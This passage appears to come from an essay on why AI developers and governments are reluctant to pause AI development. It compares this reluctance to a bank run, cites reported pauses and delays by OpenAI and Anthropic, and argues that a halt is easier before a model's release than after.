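Developers also have reasons to keep developing AI. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), and its leaders want shared safety standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. A developer that stops first may fall behind its competitors, whereas a lender who left first in 2007 got paid. Governments may fear falling behind too. Condon reports that when reporters asked about AI in September, President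 Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Developers can still choose to slow down. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and says no particular incident prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

For now, people seem more likely to keep using a flawed AI system because it is useful than to abandon it because they distrust it. Most users gain nothing by leaving before others, and some would struggle to leave at all. A sudden stop is more likely to come from a developer, a regulator or a technical failure. Stopping a model is also much easier before release, when a halt mainly delays research, than after millions of people depend on it.
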